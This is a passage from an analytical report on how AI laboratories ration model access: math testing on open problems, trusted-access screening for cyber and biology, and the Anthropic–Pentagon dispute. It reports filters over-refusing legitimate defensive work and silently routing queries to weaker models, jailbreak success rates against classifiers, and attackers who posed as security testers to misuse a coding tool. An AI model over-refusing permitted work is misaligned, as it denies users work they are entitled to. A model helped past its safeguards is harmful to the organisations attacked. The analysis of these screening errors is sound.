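Gowers also recalls trying, at about eleven, to prove the simplest case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that two cubes never add up to a third, without knowing that Euler had done it two centuries before. The attempt failed but taught Gowers a good deal about sequences of differences. So people can still learn from working on a solved problem. A doctoral student, though, would almost certainly know about a famous solution, and usually needs a new result to get a job. How much students are harmed therefore depends on what universities reward.

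M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, pressed that point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Departments count papers and journals compete for results, so Doğan finds it odd that the profession blames machines for becoming efficient at what it has rewarded people for doing for decades. Doğan also thought it naive to expect corporations to share the aims of mathematicians. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposed giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. That would ease the loss to students without any change at the laboratories, though appointment committees would have to agree on what makes an explanation good, which is much harder to judge than whether a proof is correct.

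Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected the complaint outright in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He argued that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, including a classification of finite groups that runs to thousands of pages. He noted that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody mourns the skills satellite navigation made obsolete. He would also count it as a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines.

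The comparison with navigation works for people who only need the answer, but mathematics also needs people who can tell whether the answer is to the right question. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, and a mathematician has to confirm that this statement expresses the original conjecture. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the release as a whole. If fewer people train by working on hard problems, fewer will be able to make this check.

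In its defence, OpenAI says that it wants to put its best capabilities in scientists' hands and is working towards releasing the model responsibly. It also argues that testing internal models on mathematics helps it build tools for scientists faster. This explains why the company tests on mathematics, but not why it uses problems that mathematicians are still working on. First Proof had already shown another way, using problems that its authors had solved but whose solutions they had not published.

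### An advisory group without a vote

After the declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They and the company agreed that the mathematicians would set up an independent group instead, and they invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer signed the medallists' declaration, so the group includes people from both sides of that argument. Members are unpaid and can advise any AI company, but they say they have no power to make decisions at any of them.

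OpenAI had already chosen the problems and used the compute when it asked AGMAI how to release a large number of its model's results. AGMAI's recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026), nevertheless begin by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The rest, based on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, concerns publication and includes a request that companies explain how they chose their problems. Outsiders could then criticise the choice, but the companies would still make it.

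| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Publish in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it was exploring community-hosted ones |
| Publish prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of compute |
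| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the problems |
| Explain how staff chose the problems and how many they failed to solve | Gave the number attempted |
| Fund the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to come |

OpenAI moved towards meeting most of the requests about publication, though often only partly. It rejected the only request that would have changed which problems its model attempts. It had not yet decided who would choose the recipients of its funding. That choice matters because a company that picks which of its results people study keeps steering the field after publication.

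Hairer had already warned in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), a week before the recommendations came out, that companies could simply ignore the group and would surely try to use its words for publicity. Hairer joined anyway, reasoning that mathematicians who refuse to say how companies should behave are in a poor position to complain afterwards. Jérôme Buzzi, another mathematician, replied that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had cared at all.

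The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes this kind of work with AI companies, saw the October release as proof that the sceptics were right. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central request, and adds that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. Doing so would not change OpenAI's choice of problems and would leave fewer critics close enough to influence it, though it would also deprive the company of the endorsement the association objects to.

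A gathering of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry preferred to negotiate with companies. Its report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends lasting partnerships guided by the mathematics community. If that guidance covered the choice of problems as well as their publication, it would give the field the say that AGMAI lacks, but no company is obliged to agree to it.

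### Programmes that take outside proposals

A laboratory can also let outsiders choose the problems by letting them use the model. According to Capucci (2026), who welcomed the advisory group's advice, the group told laboratories that they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

OpenAI already lets outside researchers choose their own problems for the models it sells. In the summer of 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The program did not include the model behind the October results, so OpenAI's staff could attempt problems for which the academics had no comparable tool.

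Other programmes select projects or partners. Anthropic's AI for Science, which began in May 2025, offered researchers up to $20,000 in credit to use its models over six months, with an emphasis on biology. Anthropic's staff judge applications by the applicant's scientific record, the work's likely impact and how much AI could speed it up. In the invented case, $20,000 would buy about 6,700 GPU-hours at the middle bid of $3 an hour, a sixth of what the Kenyan tuberculosis group wants.

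Google has mostly worked with institutions. In February 2025 it invited research organisations to apply for early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and experiments. Later that year it picked five institutes, including the Institute for Advanced Study, for a mathematics initiative that provides funding and access to its specialised systems.

OpenAI for Science, the company's effort to speed up research with AI, has also worked through universities. IPAM's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* announces an event that the company organised with physicists and mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, with Tao on the organising committee. Such partnerships reach researchers at institutions the company already deals with, but a group in Nairobi would have trouble getting involved.

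The company decides who gets into each of these programmes. If it used merit review, as public research bodies do, it could at least tell rejected applicants that the judges had no commercial stake in the decision. In biology and cybersecurity, companies offering trusted access also check whether applicants might misuse the answers.

Applicants to a grant programme choose the question, which both critics and supporters of the medallists would want for students. A grant programme is slower than running a model on 4,000 problems and doesn't address most problems, but someone has asked for each problem it supports and has a reason to understand the result.

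### Why famous, checkable problems attract compute

A model can produce thousands of attempted answers cheaply, so the cost of finding the good ones matters a great deal. In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Suppose a model proposed 4,000 tuberculosis compounds for the same $4 million at most, and testing each one in a laboratory cost $5,000 (an invented figure). The tests would cost $20 million, at least five times as much as the compute, and a compound that passed would still need years of trials in patients. Even in mathematics, computers can't yet check everything, since more than half of the October problems came without a complete Lean proof. OpenAI said of First Proof that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

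Checkable problems also help the company develop its models. Researchers can compare versions by counting correct solutions, and can reward a model in training for each one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI researchers Sebastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu have described mathematics as the key test on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

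Fame matters because few customers or investors can read a 199-page proof, but they can grasp that experts failed at something for decades. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who proved the zeta result would win an instant Fields Medal, and TechSpot repeated the remark to readers who had probably never heard of the zeta function. In August, OpenAI applied the test of years without progress, which measures reputation as well as difficulty. A minor problem that nobody has tried for thirty years would also pass, but would make a poor announcement.

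Outsiders can use this preference to influence what laboratories work on by writing benchmarks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, selected 68 that were still open in August 2026 for a benchmark in which AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Epoch AI runs the leading companies' models four times on each problem in a broader set and checks the answers with a program (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). It relies on an editorial board of mathematicians to judge which problems are significant. Benchmark writers can choose problems for their importance to the field, whereas a company might consider publicity.

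Researchers in other fields could try the same thing if they could turn their problem into something a program can score. For tuberculosis, that might mean predicting how strongly a compound binds to one of the bacterium's proteins. A laboratory might well take up such a test, but a good score would not mean that the compound is safe to swallow, that a clinic in Kisumu could store it or that anyone would pay for the trials. Tuberculosis also remains common in large part because of crowded housing, missed diagnoses and patients who stop treatment after two months, and no single result would count as solving those problems.

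## How laboratories screen dual-use requests

A laboratory that lets outsiders choose the problems must also decide which outsiders to refuse, and this is hardest for dual-use requests in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of such a request. OpenAI and Anthropic screen these requests with several layers of checks, and relax some of them for people who verify their identity.

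### From the request to the answer

Every customer accepts the company's written rules, called a usage policy. OpenAI's policy forbids stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. A usage policy defines what counts as misuse and allows the company to close an account after finding misuse, but it doesn't block requests by itself.

The model may then refuse. Developers train it to decline plainly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. OpenAI has added training specific to cybersecurity since GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The model has little information beyond the conversation, so it can't tell whether the user owns the server they are describing.

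Laboratories use automatic filters called classifiers, which run separately from the main model, to catch what it misses. They count these classifiers as safeguards when they divide their compute. Anthropic's classifiers can stop the main model from responding to harmful requests and to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules (The Hacker News, 2026). Its cybersecurity classifier covers planning an attack, evading defences and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

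A filter can also send a risky query to a weaker model instead of blocking it. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, passing high-risk queries to the older Opus 4.8, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. This is milder than a refusal if users know about it, but users who don't know they are getting a weaker answer have no reason to complain or try another company. Anthropic had disclosed one of Fable's guardrails deep in a 319-page safety document, and it promised more transparency after AI researchers found the disclosure and were angry, Fortune (2026) reported.

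Anthropic cited national security as one reason for downgrading or rejecting some requests. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips, and that the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Slowing another country's chip industry is a different aim from preventing hacking, so a user could accept a filter aimed at hackers but object to one aimed at chip designers.

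Under trusted access, a company checks applicants once, in advance, and then blocks fewer of their requests. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the automatic cybersecurity filters, but the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still refuses some requests, such as probing a live system for weaknesses. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer of these requests. Even verified users may not steal credentials, deploy malware, or attack other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

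### Who gets into the cybersecurity programmes

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an identity check for individuals and an invitation-only tier for security teams that needed more access. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify themselves on a web page, and companies go through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

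Members in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can look for flaws in finished software without its source code. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to models like this for customers whose use it can't see, including those who have arranged for it to keep no record of their requests. A bank or hospital that has promised its clients such secrecy might have to break that promise to use the model.

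OpenAI has restricted its stronger models more tightly. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra in September but kept the model's most powerful cyber functions for a limited group of testers. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber in November, at first to a small number of approved customers, because the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

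In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and judged it too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. AllMind AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a summary of news coverage, reports that in Anthropic's internal tests Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, 99% of them not yet repaired. It also produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the previous model. The same summary reports that Anthropic initially gave access to about 50 organisations. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, coordinated their work through what Anthropic called Project Glasswing. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

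Two months later, Anthropic gave the same partners Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. It also gave the model to what it called "select biology researchers". According to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026), Anthropic was still describing its trusted access programme as a future one. Until it opened, organisations that Anthropic had not picked had no way to apply. The US government soon ordered its own restrictions on who could use these models.

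### Who gets into the biology programmes

OpenAI's biology programmes require more paperwork. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is addressed to organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. Applicants also need channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who monitors how staff use the programme. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Approved purposes include vaccine development and supervised teaching.

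A large pharmaceutical company already has most of what is required. A small university might have to create a post to qualify, and a retired virologist with a good idea couldn't apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a narrower scheme for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. It acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

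GPT-Rosalind is a separate model that OpenAI built for the life sciences. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to select enterprise customers, including Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. OpenAI required these customers to be working to improve health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security controls.

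Through Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI pays for some teams' access to that model. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI invites qualified applicants worldwide, including universities and nonprofits, to propose defensive tools such as disease models and early warning systems. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones. OpenAI announced wider access for governments at the same time, but only for select American and allied partners.

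| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What members get | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, type of plan, defensive purpose | Fewer blocked requests; in the top tier, models that refuse less | People who fail the identity check or have no eligible plan |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, research purpose, controls on staff | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work | Independent researchers, institutions without such controls |
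| GPT-Rosalind at launch | Select enterprise customers | Health purpose, governance, security | A model built for life sciences | Everyone without an enterprise account |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide | Defensive purpose, public benefit | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind | Teams whose work is not defensive |
| Project Glasswing, as first run | Nobody; Anthropic chose about 50 organisations | Anthropic's own judgement | Mythos Preview and usage credits | Everyone else |

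### Losing access and trying to get it back

A refused or expelled member has few ways to contest the decision. The biology terms contain no appeal procedure, and OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. It can also change the terms by posting a new version.

OpenAI publishes steps for cybersecurity users who lose access over a security setting to correct the setting and verify again. Those steps did little for some users who lost access through OpenAI's own mistake. In August 2026, a technical error ended Daybreak Blue access for a limited set of users. OpenAI apologised and asked them to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

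One user wrote in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that the new check had found them ineligible after more than a month as an approved member. Support staff said they could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, lost access in July when a paid plan lapsed. An email told the user to contact support about any error, but support replied that it could not override the system. The message shown to failed applicants, quoted in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, does not specify whether OpenAI could not verify their identity or their account is ineligible.

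Forums attract people with complaints, so these threads can't show how many users regained access without trouble. They do show that the staff these users could reach had no power over the decision. ZURB reported in a newsletter that the researchers who lost access were all outside the United States and Europe. The pattern may have an innocent technical cause, such as a fault in how the system reads some countries' identity documents, but the affected researchers would want more explanation than an apology gives.

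Security vendors can apply to a partner programme to build OpenAI's cyber models into what they sell. OpenAI reviews their interest forms and contacts those it considers a good fit, so a vendor that hears nothing has no decision to dispute.

### Measured errors

Screening can refuse honest people and can also let misuse through. There is better evidence about efforts to reduce these errors than about how often they happen.

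Many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading companies' models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its filters also block legitimate defensive work. It measured how much less often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, but only vetted users get that model, so the result doesn't show how often the filters stop a hospital technician with an ordinary account.

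*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) contains the clearest published measurement of how often filters miss harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones. Anthropic tested filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Without the filters, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. On a sample of ordinary customer conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by nearly a quarter.

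A rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals of honest requests would probably affect some customers more than others. If one conversation in a hundred concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on those, an additional 38% of biology conversations would be refused, while nearly every other customer would notice nothing. To learn how its filters affect researchers, a laboratory has to measure their refusal rate separately.

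The 4.4% also comes from automated attempts, and a determined person can do better. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight challenges within days.

Screening has also missed real misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had posed as employees of a security firm testing defences. The case supports checking who users are, since the attackers lied about their identity and nobody checked it. But a state could also set up a real company with real papers, which a passport check would not catch.

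ZURB reported that Anthropic had left an older model, Opus 4.6, available after it produced banned content in ten of ten tries. Those tries were by people looking for a failure, so they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the US government brought up the risk of a jailbreak. These cases don't show the rate of misuse, because a company can count only the misuse it detects.

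On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the pause among the company's voluntary steps. The pause is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model.

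The pause is more convincing than a promise because it costs Anthropic sales. It also makes every ordinary customer wait to keep out the few who would misuse the model. Better classifiers for filtering requests would let honest customers in sooner. Anthropic had already relied on broad filters to release Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, one of its product heads, said at the time that this was the only safe way to offer the model widely, and that the company hoped to make the filters more precise.

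### What the error rates imply

Even an accurate check turns away many more honest people than dangerous ones when dangerous people are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and 10 of them mean harm. If the check rejects 90% of the harmful applicants and 5% of the honest ones (invented rates), it turns away 9 harmful applicants and about 500 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the rejected applicants are dangerous.

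The number of honest applicants a check turns away for each harmful one it stops depends heavily on how many applicants mean harm, which nobody knows. If a check stops 90% of harmful applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, and 100 of 10,000 applicants mean harm, it would stop 90 of them and turn away 495 honest people, or 5.5 for each harmful applicant stopped. If only one of the 10,000 means harm, the same check would turn away about 500 honest people for a 90% chance of stopping that person.

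Refusing 500 honest applicants to stop 9 dangerous ones does more good than harm only if the harm avoided by stopping one dangerous applicant is more than about 55 times the loss from refusing one honest applicant. If a refusal costs an honest security researcher $10,000 worth of work, stopping a dangerous applicant has to prevent more than roughly $555,000 in harm. Some ransomware attacks on hospitals cost more than that, but many petty frauds cost much less.

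The result is different in biology because the worst case is much worse. A harmful applicant with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion pandemic represents an expected loss of $100 million, about 180 times the threshold. A laboratory could therefore reasonably apply a check to virologists that would be far too strict for people who test websites. However, this conclusion depends on the one-in-10,000 estimate, and a company could justify almost any refusal by using a higher one.

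Both losses shrink if the people refused can go elsewhere. If nine out of ten attackers would switch to an equally capable model from another company, refusing them prevents only a tenth of the harm. A refused defender can also switch, or keep using the ordinary version of the same model, so losing trusted access is rarely a total loss. But c should include harm to others. If the refused researcher would have found a flaw in software that a thousand hospitals use, $10,000 is far too low.

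A laboratory deciding how strictly to screen requests should compare one setting with another. Suppose 10 of about 10,000 applicants are harmful. A looser check that rejects 70% of the harmful applicants and 1% of the honest ones stops 7 and turns away about 100. A stricter check stops 9 and turns away about 500 honest applicants, an average of about 55 for each harmful applicant stopped. But compared with the looser check, it stops only two more harmful applicants and turns away 400 more honest ones, or 200 for each. A company could accept the average of 55 and still decide that 200 is too many.

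Appeals can improve the ratio without loosening the check. Suppose 60% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and reviewers reinstate 80% of those. About 240 get in and 260 remain outside. If six of the nine harmful applicants also appeal and one of them fools the reviewers, the programme has stopped eight harmful applicants and turned away 260 honest ones, or about 32 honest applicants for each harmful one. Reviewing the roughly 306 appeals at two hours each would take one person about 15 weeks, a small expense for a company that spends billions on compute each quarter.

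Reviewers would need evidence the automatic check lacked, such as a letter from an employer or a record of flaws the applicant has reported. Rerunning the same passport through the same software, as the users on OpenAI's forum had to do, will usually produce the same result.

### Defenders first

The companies defend these programmes mainly by arguing that defenders should get strong capabilities before attackers do. OpenAI points out that digital systems were full of flaws before AI, and that attackers already get more out of existing models by giving them more computing time. Other companies, including some that publish their models for anyone to download, will soon offer similar abilities. Withholding a model from everyone would then leave the flaws in place until an attacker found them with another model, while giving it to defenders first gives them some time to fix them.

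Speed matters because users are most exposed between the announcement of a flaw and its repair. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic found a Mythos-class model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, and sometimes minutes, when this used to take weeks. A fix also gives lasting protection against the flaw to everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to the model. OpenAI credits its tool Codex Security with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of critical or high-severity flaws.

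The value of the head start depends on how much defenders can repair while it lasts. Of the thousands of flaws that Mythos found, 99% had no fix when Anthropic announced the model, which suggests that finding flaws has become easier than fixing them. As the list of unrepaired flaws grows, it also becomes more worth stealing. The argument for a head start is weaker in biology, because no one can send out a vaccine like a software update, and a few months would barely cover the early stages of making one. It is stronger for defences that are quick to set up, such as screening DNA orders.

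Critics who accept all this can still object to how companies pick the defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined Trusted Access for Cyber by mid-April, all of them American and eight of them banks or asset managers. The Glasswing partners named above are among the largest companies in the world. A security firm with early access can offer its clients something that competitors without it can't, so the laboratory also influences who wins contracts. The partner programme adds to this influence because, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) explained, it lets vetted vendors use trusted access in the products they sell.

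Size is a defensible criterion when a large firm maintains widely used software. When Apple or Google fixes a flaw, the fix protects phones in Nairobi as well as New York. That reasoning applies much better to makers of operating systems and browsers than to asset managers, who mainly protect themselves and their clients. Existing contracts are harder to justify as a criterion. They show that a customer has paid before, but a hospital software firm that has always bought from a competitor is no more likely to be dangerous than an existing customer.

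OpenAI replies that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants objective criteria and automatic checks so that nobody at the company picks favourites. The criteria it lists don't include nationality. Automatic checks do remove one kind of favouritism, but the forum complaints show that they cause problems when nobody can correct them. Objective rules can also favour rich countries if people there are more likely to have a passport the software can read and a qualifying plan.

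OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion in cheaper access, training and support for organisations that could not otherwise afford its tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the money is for recipients such as electric grid operators, local governments and volunteers who maintain open-source software, over six months. This answers much of the objection about size but not the one about nationality, because the programme starts in the United States and reaches partner countries later, and OpenAI decides which countries count as partners.

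### The security firm and the virologists

In the invented case, the security firm and the virology laboratory must pass vetting before anyone compares them with the other applicants. The security firm wants 30,000 GPU-hours to find flaws in hospital software. Under rules like Daybreak's, it would have to verify its identity, secure its accounts and do only authorised work, which here means work permitted by the hospitals or the software's makers. The virology laboratory wants 20,000 GPU-hours to forecast influenza strains. It would have to show institutional backing and name someone to oversee its staff's use. Forecasting for vaccine makers fits the approved purposes, but asking which mutations would help the virus spread comes much closer to what the filters are meant to block.

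Of the five applicants, the virologists have the second-highest merit score and the security firm the third, but neither score matters if the applicant fails vetting. If two honest applicants each face a 5% chance of wrongful refusal, the chance that at least one is refused is almost 10%. A slow decision could also exclude an applicant if the pool's owner hands out the hours before vetting is finished.

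Refusing both dual-use applicants would leave more hours for the other three, which want 130,000 from a pool of 100,000. Under an equal proportional cut, the defence ministry's award would rise from 27,778 hours to 38,462 and the Kenyan group's from 22,222 to 30,769. But a filter could also flag the Kenyan group's questions about why some tuberculosis strains resist drugs, because the tuberculosis bacterium is a dangerous pathogen, even though nobody marked that application as dual-use. The university would then need the same staff controls as the virologists, and it might learn this only when the model stopped answering.

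## What governments can demand when they buy AI

The defence ministry in the invented case has an advantage over the other four applicants because a large public buyer can negotiate the rules a laboratory applies to it. OpenAI forbids even its vetted security researchers to attack other people's systems without permission. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations.

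### How a purchase steers a model

When an agency buys the use of a model, its staff choose the problems, the contract fixes the permitted uses, and the budget limits how much computing they get. Paying doesn't by itself remove a laboratory's filters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government to let the agency use the model for its mission. An independent researcher with the same questions would have had nobody to negotiate with. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the episode as part of its account of the government's dealings with Anthropic, which relies mostly on undisputed evidence.

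National security agencies use a separate version of Claude called Claude Gov. It scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring can't block an answer. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's requests, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The company's limits on military use were therefore only promises in a contract, and Anthropic would have learned of a breach by the Pentagon only if somebody told it.

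The main agreements of 2025 were large in number and small in money.

| Date | Buyer | Company | Price or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Defense Department | OpenAI | Up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Defense Department | Anthropic, Google and xAI | Up to $200 million each |
| August 2025 | General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies | OpenAI and Anthropic | $1 per agency |
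| August 2025 | General Services Administration | Google | $0.47 per agency |
| September 2025 | General Services Administration | xAI | $0.42 per agency |

A ceiling limits what the department may spend but doesn't oblige it to spend anything. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so the full $200 million would come to $25 million a quarter, less than half a percent of what the company was spending on compute and infrastructure each quarter by mid-2026. At the invented ministry's bid of $3 an hour, the full amount would buy about 67 million GPU-hours, enough to run 3,800 chips continuously for two years. The actual number would be lower, because the money also had to pay for fitting the models into the department's systems.

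A company that charges a civilian agency a dollar for its model is giving the model away, presumably to win a customer who will pay later. The company, rather than the price, determines how much capacity the agency gets.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to drop two that had always been in its defence policy. These banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

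Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address" and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, his objection was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave.

These limits had not worried the department before. While they were in force, it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from his own policy.

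Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

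Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

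### Deals with other companies, and a ban for Anthropic

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Both OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. OpenAI nonetheless said that its deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that it would keep its own safety systems running on the model. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal "safety theater". If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, and the main difference was whether the limits restated existing law or went beyond it. The public can't check that description without the full contract.

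A supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its national security systems. The law Hegseth cited in his formal letter dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry left the military open to sabotage. Canadian Lawyer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the government normally uses the label for U.S. adversaries such as China.

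Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified the decision in a four-page memo he wrote three days after Hegseth announced it. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

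The government's power over Anthropic came much less from its own spending than from its influence over what other companies bought. Anthropic could easily have survived losing a $200 million agreement, but it told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defence contractors would have to drop Claude too. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion.

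### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | The 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | A 2018 law on federal supply chains (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
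| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
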